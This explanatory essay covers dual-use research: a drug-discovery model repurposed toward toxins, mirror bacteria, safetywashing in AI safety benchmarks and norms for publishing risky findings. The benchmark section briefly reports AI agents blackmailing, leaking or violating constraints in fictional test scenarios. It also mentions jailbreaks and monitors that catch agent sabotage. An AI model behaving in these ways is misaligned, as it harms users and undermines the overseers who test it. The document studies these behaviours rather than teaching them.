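Researchers can also create a dangerous tool without noticing. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked for a small American company that used AI to look for new drugs. Their program proposed molecules and penalized any that it predicted would be toxic. When a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to discuss misuse, the team tried rewarding toxicity instead. Within hours the program had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

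The team described the exercise in a 2022 paper but left out the details that would help someone repeat it. They didn't make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would work as predicted. Making a chemical weapon also requires ingredients, equipment and skill that no program supplies. But the exercise shows why it can be impossible to remove the harmful use from a protective tool. The program had to identify poisons in order to avoid them, and the same ability was enough for it to search for them instead.

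Urbina and colleagues admitted that they had never thought about this before the invitation. Their job was to find drugs, and neither customers nor journals had given them a reason to ask what else the program could do.

### Giving up mirror life

Scientists can also decide against a technology before anyone knows how to make it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such an organism and that few natural enemies could attack it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

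Some of the 38 had been trying to create mirror cells themselves. They thought success was probably at least a decade away, so no laboratory was about to lose a discovery to a rival, and no company had a product to withdraw. The scientists also supported continued work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and could be used in longer-lasting drugs. Researchers could therefore give up the most dangerous goal and keep many of the benefits.

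Szilard complained in 1935 that people would think it too early to act until it was too late. The mirror-life scientists acted while it still looked early, and the American government soon adopted part of their proposal. Wain-Hobson points out that a footnote in the 2026 policy includes creating mirror organisms in the funding ban. But nobody has yet had to keep the promise when breaking it would bring fame or money.

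### What is a year of science worth?

These cases involve unusually dangerous research. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy asked whether faster science is good on the whole if it also helps people create deadlier viruses. He compared the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. People lose some income and health because of the pause, but it also delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to make such viruses.

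Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. The child is born just as the dangerous period begins, and from then on everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year. Pausing science would spare the child one year of that danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss from not pausing is 2d lifetimes.

The benefits go to the grandchild. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 per cent in every later year, which he counts as 0.125 per cent of a lifetime's welfare. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. He credits science with 56 per cent of that rise, which adds another 0.261 per cent. The costs and benefits are equal when

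2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19%.

If the extra danger is below 0.19 per cent a year, the family is better off without the pause.

His full models cover the whole world and include a long delay before the benefits arrive. He allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and 54 more for the technology to reach the average person, whereas a virus can cross the world in weeks. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a useful guide. The break-even danger falls only slightly, to between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year. That would kill about as many people each year as Covid did in 2021, or somewhat more.

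Clancy took his estimates of the danger from two groups in a 2022 forecasting tournament. One group was superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events over short periods, and the other was specialists. The specialists' estimates of this danger come from only 14 experts on biological threats.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
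| Break-even for that chance | 0.13–0.15% | 0.13–0.15% |
| Chance of human extinction, per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | About 19,000–91,000 years of present welfare | About 95–470 years of present welfare |

Both groups' estimates of added deaths are far below the break-even level, so science is clearly worth it if we ignore extinction. If we include extinction, the answer depends on which forecasts are right and on the value of the long-run future, which Clancy measures in years of the present population's welfare.

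In his more realistic model of health, an extra year of science is worth about 11 days of the whole world's present welfare on the superforecasters' figures, and about 8 days on the experts'. If the long-run future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, the expected loss from the added extinction risk is about 14 hours on the superforecasters' figures, so science should continue. On the experts' figures, the loss is about 83 days, ten times what the science is worth.

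Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave higher odds to natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests to him that some experts are pessimistic in general. In an earlier exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological weapons attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there seems to have been only one. This last comparison is weak evidence, because one attack more or less would change it. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions about the next few years, not about technologies that don't exist yet.

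Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and another even chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He doesn't draw a final conclusion from this because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. But if we use his figures and ignore any extinctions that faster science might prevent, a pause is better once the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare, and many people would value it at more than that.

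Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and safer science as mostly separate goals, except in unusually risky fields such as gain-of-function research. This is sensible advice for a funder who supports science in general. But the calculation averages over all research, so a good result for a year of science doesn't justify any particular experiment.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

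AI companies are in much the same position as Joliot in 1939, because none can be sure that its rivals will wait. Unlike the mirror-life scientists, Joliot also had a commercial reason to publish, because he expected his discovery to create an industry.

The comparison is weaker for physical materials. A government that knows how a nuclear bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large factories to produce. Biology has fewer such barriers, but most people who want to build a virus from its genetic code would have to order DNA from a supplier. Ashwin Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. From 13 October 2026, an American standard required them to screen for sequences with dangerous functions as well as those that resemble known threats, but the promised guidance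 hadn't appeared by early October.

Training a frontier AI model requires huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. But once the model exists, anyone who downloads or steals it can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than training required. Controlling AI hardware is therefore most useful before training finishes, while controls on uranium remain useful even after knowledge of how to build a bomb has spread.

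Governments also have less influence over AI research because they pay for less of it. The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research works by withdrawing federal money, which many university biologists depend on. A similar ban would hardly affect an AI company funded by investors and customers. Nuclear power is a better precedent, since governments license privately owned reactors and inspect their fuel, but AI companies generally don't need a licence to train a model.

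The 2026 biology policy is cautious about restricting AI, even within biology. Wain-Hobson explains that purely computational work remains allowed unless it involves a foreign organisation or country on the government's list of concerns. The White House will set up a group to monitor such work instead of banning funding for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A biological version of Urbina's exercise could therefore still get federal money if it stayed on a computer.

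Because of commercial demand, AI developers lose much more by holding back than biologists do. Hardly anyone would pay for a more contagious flu virus or a mirror bacterium, so only a few scientists lose some papers and grants by giving them up. AI companies sell the same general abilities that make their models dangerous, so a company that gave them up would have little left to sell.

Clancy left the dangers of AI itself out of his estimate, partly because companies outside the academic system do most of the leading work. His method could be applied to AI, but some of the inputs would change a lot. A company can release a useful model to millions of people in a day, so the benefits wouldn't take 74 years to arrive. Progress would then be worthwhile at a higher level of danger, but a harmful model could spread just as quickly.

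AI could also change the answer for biology. If scientists have already published all the information needed to make a catastrophic virus, and terrorists lack only the skill to use it, slowing biological research would no longer delay the danger. AI companies would have to delay it instead, by preventing their models from supplying that skill.

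## How can one test whether research improves safety more than capability?

A researcher can measure how much a new method improves a safety score, then subtract the improvement that a more capable model would have brought anyway. If nothing is left, the method may still be useful, but it is ordinary capability progress. This test catches some false claims of safety progress, but it misses much of what happens once other people build on the research.

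### Measuring safety and capability together

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Hendrycks and Mazeika, proposes the test and illustrates it with three models on a graph of general capability against a safety measure. Model A is the starting point. Model B has a better safety score than A but is no more capable, while Model C is better than A on both measures. Model B is more clearly an advance in safety, because the extra capability in Model C, called the capability externality of the method that produced it, could raise or lower the risk.

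Hendrycks and Mazeika give a real example, anomaly detection, which is noticing inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. A model trained to tell cats from dogs, for instance, should flag an X-ray instead of calling it a dog. They plotted image-recognition models' accuracy against their anomaly detection scores and found that more accurate models generally scored higher. A method that raised accuracy therefore raised the safety score too, but it made the model no safer than one would expect at that accuracy. The plot also showed that researchers could improve anomaly detection without making a model much more accurate.

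An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose each extra point of accuracy normally brings 0.8 points of a safety score. The differential gain is then

change in safety score − 0.8 × change in accuracy.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in safety score | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +5 | +4 | 0 |
| New anomaly detector | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Better training data | +5 | +6 | +2 |

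The larger model does not improve the balance between safety and capability, although its safety score rises more than the new detector's. Better training data does improve the balance, but it also raises capability by five points. Hendrycks and Mazeika would accept this as differential progress, but their more cautious advice is to avoid such capability externalities, which favours the detector.

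The answer depends on the normal rate of 0.8 points of safety per point of accuracy. If the rate were only 0.5, the larger model would have a differential gain of 1.5. Researchers should therefore estimate the rate from many models before they see their own results.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest choosing narrower goals. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies). Improving accuracy increases capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration instead.

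Some researchers object that they have to advance capability to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can use models that others have improved. This approach is reasonable while most of the money goes to capability, because better models will arrive soon anyway. But it doesn't help university researchers who can't get access to those models.

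Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to people who want to race ahead because their own motives are good. They argue that a large lead over the whole field would be very hard to keep, and that even with such a lead, spending more on safety research might reduce risk further.

They say less in reply to critics who fear that safety work will create false confidence and lead companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they wrote that many companies still had no credible safety effort, and that the field should guard against false confidence in the future. Leading companies now employ hundreds of safety staff, so the worry deserves a fuller answer.

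### Which safety tests mostly measure capability?

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied the same idea to safety tests. If more capable models almost always do better on a safety test, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model. It can then present the higher score as progress in safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

They began by building a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that separates the models most. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its score is

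capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

This single score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small model by the Chinese company Alibaba to 4.85 for a large model by the French company Mistral.

The next step was to compare how capability and each safety test ranked the models. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

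ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For comparison, the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. They turned every safety score so that higher meant safer, and found these correlations for chat models:

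| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions correctly | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
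| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half the safety tests in the study were closely correlated with capability. The ethics results suggest why the tests differed. More capable models knew more about what people consider wrong, but they were no less likely to do harm in a game. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this distinction between knowledge and behavior as a rule, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict which tests would correlate with capability.

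How researchers score a test can matter as much as its subject. On a test of general knowledge, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The two differ because the Brier score penalizes wrong answers as well as misjudged confidence.

Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always assigns its answers 60 per cent confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is right 90 per cent of the time and always assigns its answers 80 per cent confidence. Its Brier score is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second model ranks higher despite its worse calibration, because it is more accurate.

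Ren and colleagues also judged some tests too quickly. GPQA's questions were meant to be hard enough for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. A model's raw score on those questions reflects its capability. But an experiment could give the same questions to people with and without a new method of checking the AI's answers, and the people's improvement would measure how much the method helps, which the raw score doesn't.

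### Do the results hold for newer models?

None of the 26 chat models is newer than 2024, so the correlations are not a guide to the models of 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study on newer models. In the closest attempt, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

Wang and colleagues again found that a safety test's correlation with capability depends on how the test is scored. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. When they gave equal weight to spotting unsafe records and clearing safe ones, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71. When they counted only the safe records that a model correctly cleared, it was 0.16.

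A safety test can also be poor for reasons unrelated to capability. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings are correct because that is the share of unsafe records in the test. Its score is

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

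That beats five of the 21 real models with usable results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A company that picked its models by this score could end up with one that raises an alarm over everything.

Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64 between clearing safe records and refusing harmful tasks, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. In a sample of 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.39 in either direction one time in 20. The models in the 2024 study were also closely related in some cases, as eight belonged to the same Alibaba family. Its figures for jailbreaks and discrimination are therefore too close to zero to show any clear link with capability.

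Later studies support the conclusion that more capable models don't reliably behave more safely. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, the correlation between safety and general capability was only about 0.10. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, with the largest increases in xAI's Grok (22.8 percentage points) and OpenAI's GPT (14.9).

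The newer studies also support Ren and colleagues less directly, by measuring capability with two tests that researchers once used to study safety. *PropensityBench* takes its capability scores from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Ren and colleagues had listed an earlier version of the same ranking among tests of alignment, and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Wang and colleagues use the other test, GPQA, as a measure of capability.

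### How capability gains come to count as safety

Ren and colleagues offer three explanations for safetywashing. People often assume a paper is about safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, even if the same paper would look like ordinary capability work under other names. Companies want to appear responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. Researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

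All three are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how common each one is. Its best example comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. One part of BBQ checks whether a model can read by asking questions whose answers are clearly stated in the text. Results on this part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues call this an honest mistake, and it may have been.

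The explanation about grants matters most for anyone who wants to correct the imbalance with money, because the more safety funding there is, the more researchers can gain by relabelling capability work as safety work. Suppose a foundation raises its safety budget from $50 million to $100 million, and a fifth of the new money goes to capability projects with new titles. Safety research gains $40 million instead of $50 million, and capability research gains $10 million from a donor who wanted to slow it down.

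Ren and colleagues doubt that voluntary conventions will solve the problem. In some areas, researchers compare safety methods only on the same model, which removes differences in capability between models. But early research on recognising blurred or damaged images used scores that corrected for a model's general accuracy, and later researchers went back to scores that didn't. Ren and colleagues therefore want the correction built into the test, as it is in the better of the two calibration measures. They also want anyone who publishes a new safety test to report its correlation with capability.

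### Do risk sheets constrain anyone?

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire of 15 questions that researchers can attach to a paper to cover effects that a test can't capture. Researchers explain how their work might reduce existential risk and describe one way it could speed up capability or make the danger arrive sooner. They also say whether it helps with general goals such as planning or efficiency, and whether it conflicts with commercial value. Hendrycks and Mazeika state in the instructions that no single answer decides whether the work reduces existential risk.

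*Representation Engineering* includes a completed sheet. The paper argues that its method improves safety more than capability because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. It also admits that the method's success might encourage companies and countries to race, which is more candid than most papers' answers. But its answer about possible harms omits that the method can push a model towards lying as well as away from it.

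The sheet also gives an argument where a measurement would have been more convincing. The paper reports that the method raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. *Safetywashing*, a later paper with several of the same authors, classed TruthfulQA as mostly a test of capability. The gain may still be a real improvement in honesty, because the team made its change without training a more capable model. Listing the model's scores on general tests before and after the change would have helped settle this.

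A second sheet appears in Hou and Green's *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a short essay on how the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world affect one another. They conclude that their work "promotes safety more than hindering it". They accept that someone could use their ideas to set AI systems against each other, but say that malicious people already know how to do such things. They may be right, and a philosophical essay has little to measure. Still, they could judge their own work favourably without giving anyone a way to check that judgement.

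Both sheets come from people who had already decided to publish, and neither records that the questions changed the research. The sheets may still have an effect, since a researcher who dropped a project after answering the questions would probably never publish her answers. But a researcher whose career depends on the paper is a poor judge of whether the research should be done. The sheet would constrain her more if she completed it before starting the work and someone else could question her answers.

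### What the measurements miss

A correlation across many models can't show what any one project caused. Suppose the companies that train the biggest models also spend the most on teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal scores will rise with capability, even if making a model bigger doesn't make it more likely to refuse. A funder who looked only at the correlation might conclude that bigger models will refuse dangerous requests without this training, and stop funding it.

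Results from the 2024 study suggest that training can change these correlations. Among 27 base models, which hadn't yet been trained as chatbots, the correlation between capability and resisting human-written jailbreaks was −0.79, compared with −0.31 among the chat models. This is probably because companies had taught many of the chat models to refuse, which weakened the tendency of more capable models to give more harmful answers.

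A better way to judge a method is to train two copies of a model, identical except that only one uses the method, and test both for safety and capability. Companies could use such comparisons to classify mixed projects. Anthropic's rule currently counts these as capability work when they advance safety and capability equally. The comparison would be affordable for a method applied late in training, but training a frontier model twice from the beginning would be very expensive.

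Even a careful comparison can give the wrong answer if it uses the wrong capability tests. RLHF made GPT-3 much more useful while lowering its results on several standard language tests. A researcher who relied on those tests would have found no capability externality and might have approved RLHF as unusually pure safety work.

Before-and-after tests also miss what other people do with an idea. The discovery of induction heads didn't change any model when Anthropic's researchers published it, so its measured externality would have been zero. It contributed to capability only later, when another team used it to design a faster kind of model. Tests are therefore more informative about finished tools than about scientific findings, and most of the danger from dual-use understanding comes from findings.

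Percentage-point gains can be misleading too. Raising a safety score from 50 to 59 per cent removes 18 per cent of failures, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent removes 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer to count "nines of reliability", where 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. They argue that for an existential risk, where even one failure is too many, extra nines remain valuable long after most industries would stop pursuing them.

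Ren and colleagues also suggest that if a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist. This sensibly directs scarce researchers towards jailbreaks and sycophancy, for example. But the suggestion is harder to accept, because a rank correlation does not measure how fast a problem shrinks. If five models of increasing capability scored 60, 60.5, 61, 61.5 and 62 per cent on a safety test, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the best model would still fail 38 per cent of the time.

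A problem may also shrink too slowly to be solved in time. Suppose a program that monitors AI agents catches 90 per cent of attempted sabotage, and improves by three percentage points a year as models become more capable. It will reach 99 per cent in three years. If companies plan to let agents run power stations next year, a safety team that gets it to 99 per cent by then has done valuable work, even though more capable models would eventually have brought the same improvement. By the 2022 test, the team would also have made a differential gain, provided its method didn't make the agents more capable. Similarly, anomaly detection improves as models become more accurate, but researchers have still found ways to improve it separately. A high correlation with capability is therefore a good reason to demand better evidence from a safety project, but not to reject it without considering what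 it adds and when.

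## What changes to publishing, grants and careers have been tried?

AI conferences, universities and funders have tried in several ways to make researchers consider the harm their work might do. The changes that have been studied closely mostly affected what researchers wrote rather than the research itself. The best evidence that research changed comes from Stanford University, where one funder held back grants until applicants had addressed the risks to society. There is still no good general rule for when to keep a risky finding secret, partly because secrecy slows safety work too.

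### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker first and the public later. Critics also used the comparison with computer security, to argue for a faster release. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that the delay was futile, and one of them pointed out that security delays often last only about a month.

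Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the comparison holds and propose weighing how much a publication would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the same thing anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if the finding is new to them and leads more people to look for a fix, provided that a good fix exists and can reach everyone who needs it.

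The answers are quite different for a software flaw and for a method of imitating voices, which criminals have already used to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone:

| | Flaw in a program | Method of imitating voices |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often, because flaws are common and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some governments perhaps, but probably few criminals |
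| Is there a good fix? | Usually, and often within weeks | Not a simple one, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Yes, through automatic updates | Only if people change their habits or let software monitor their calls |

Software that detects AI-generated content is of limited help. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover that could both write fake news and detect it. But an attacker who has the detector can throw away the articles it catches and publish the rest, and the team found that these remaining articles were harder to detect.

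Researchers can also publish only part of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. A new idea helps experts who hadn't thought of it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford the training. A team that fears ordinary criminals more than governments might therefore publish its idea and withhold the model. This protection may not last, because other researchers often turn a published idea into easy-to-use tools.

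They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will enable more misuse than it prevents in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science and wrote mainly about deliberate attacks, but they suggest that the same reasoning applies to careless use, which is closer to the worry that safety findings will speed up capability work. Making a more capable system safe would probably take much longer than fixing a program.

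Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore that argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for people writing a common rule, but it is hard on a team that acts alone, which may lose credit for a discovery and delay its publication by only a few weeks.

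### The most optimistic group decides

A shared rule on publishing is hard to keep because any group that makes a discovery can publish it without the others' agreement. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

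Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Suppose that ten groups have discovered the same thing, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. One group keeps quiet with a probability of 0.95, and all ten do so with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If p is each group's chance of misjudging and N is the number of groups, the chance that at least one publishes is

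P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The chance of publication is therefore about 40 per cent, even though every group is careful and wants only the common good. With 20 groups it is 64 per cent. The formula assumes the groups make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same expert's advice, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 5 per cent.

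Science also rewards whoever publishes first, which makes the problem worse. If the hope of a famous paper raised each group's chance of misjudging from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance of publication would rise from 40 to 65 per cent.

The groups can reduce the risk by sharing their reasoning or by taking a vote. If publishing required a majority, and the ten groups still made their mistakes independently, the chance of wrongly publishing would be about three in a million. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the next year.

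A group that can't contact the others can require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, groups' estimates are typically wrong by about one point. If only one group could act, it should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If four groups could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least about one point, because the most optimistic group is probably mistaken. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* makes the related point that the problem is not inherent to all groups.

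By the same arithmetic, good research can go unpublished when any one person can block it. If five managers must all approve a safety paper, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the company will suppress 23 per cent of the papers it should publish.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this admission and defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past scholars may have deferred too much to authority. The historical record also can't include an act that ended humanity, so it is a poor guide to findings that might contribute to extinction,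 though a better one to whistleblowing, which usually can't do that kind of damage.

### What does secrecy cost?

There are good reasons to withhold some safety findings. A description of how to get round a model's safeguards helps attackers for as long as people use that model. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn from published papers how AI systems misbehave and copy it. The main worry about interpretability is that it will help capability work.

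Commenters on the LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* disagree about whether publishing helps safety more than capability. One thinks it clearly helps safety, because so many more people work on capability than on interpretability that each paper adds proportionally more to the smaller field. Another replies that current tools are harmless only because they aren't very good, and that anything that helps people align a network will help them improve it by about as much. Researchers may also need years to learn whether a finding is more useful for safety or for capability.

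The first argument is correct only if capability researchers can't use the paper much better than safety researchers can. Suppose a paper saves each of 600 safety researchers a month and each of 6,000 capability researchers a day. Safety research gains 600 months of work and capability research about 200, so publication helps safety more in total and much more relative to its size. If the paper also saved each capability researcher a month, both fields would advance by the same proportion, and AI would become more powerful sooner.

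Secrecy also means that fewer people look for mistakes. Because Anthropic had published its methods for finding concepts inside a model, outsiders could repeat the work and show that some of the supposed concepts respond to unrelated words. One comment in the LessWrong debate compares interpretability tools to early cars, which improved because thousands of people used them and made small changes. The commenter would accept capability arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let anyone look inside a model. The value of that trade depends on how well the tools work, since with a tool that misses deception, capability would still arrive six months sooner and people might be falsely reassured.

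Companies that keep their findings secret also repeat each other's work. If five companies each spend $20 million developing the same way to monitor AI agents, they waste $80 million that could have paid for other safety research. Secrecy also hurts junior researchers, who can't show future employers work they aren't allowed to describe. Publishing the work later under its original date, as in Breit's plan for fission papers, would partly solve this problem.

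The most serious harm is that a less careful company may never learn how to make its models safer. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several selfish reasons for a company to withhold its safety research. It may want to be known as the only safe company, or to comply with future regulations before its rivals can. If a safety method is too expensive for the company to use, publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. People in the self-driving car industry said in interviews that safety knowledge is a competitive advantage, which helps explain why companies are reluctant to share crash data.

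The evidence about AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing such work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An Anthropic researcher said staff are "generally very free to publish things" but have to weigh the time it takes. Much of the unpublished work may be routine engineering that nobody had time to write up.

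Outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding a paper because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests letting independent auditors see unpublished research under a confidentiality agreement. This seems better than a general duty to publish, because an auditor could agree that a dangerous method should stay secret but object when a company withholds one that would only help rivals protect their customers.

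### Sharing with some people but not others

Many researchers already show a sensitive draft to a few trusted colleagues before deciding whether to publish it. This keeps some of the benefit of criticism, but the risk of a leak grows with each reader. If each of 20 readers has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the draft, the chance that it leaks is 33 per cent. Newcomers and critics are also unlikely to receive the draft, although they may be the most likely to notice a mistake that the trusted colleagues missed.

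In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, weaknesses and new capabilities in their most advanced models. The agreement's public description doesn't appear to cover methods of making models safer, so a careless company might learn about a new threat without learning what to do about it. It is also unclear whether anyone can enforce the agreement.

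Rival states have more reason to be suspicious of each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that joint safety research could make a rival's AI more capable, as research on RLHF would, or reveal military secrets. For example, testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowledge that no government wants to share. A partner could also hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software the two countries develop together.

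Bucknall and colleagues think that research on verification (checking whether the other side is doing what it promised) and on protocols (agreed procedures) may be especially suitable for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of verifying nuclear agreements despite their rivalry. Verification would also make it easier for rivals to slow down together. But Bucknall and colleagues compared only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, so an area that is safe to share isn't necessarily the one where sharing would achieve most.

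### Conferences that ask about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and authors effectively opted out in about 10 per cent of papers, for example by writing "not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 1 per cent for papers on the social aspects of AI. Authors also used words such as "positive" more often than words such as "negative", though word counts are a crude measure of honesty.

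Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI still turned GPT-3 into a product, which the rule did not forbid.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) surveyed researchers about the broader impact requirement. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the 50 respondents showed "nonchalance" and found the statement a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it. Researchers who spend two hours on a statement at the end of a project may be able to describe a danger, but they rarely have time to change the project in response.

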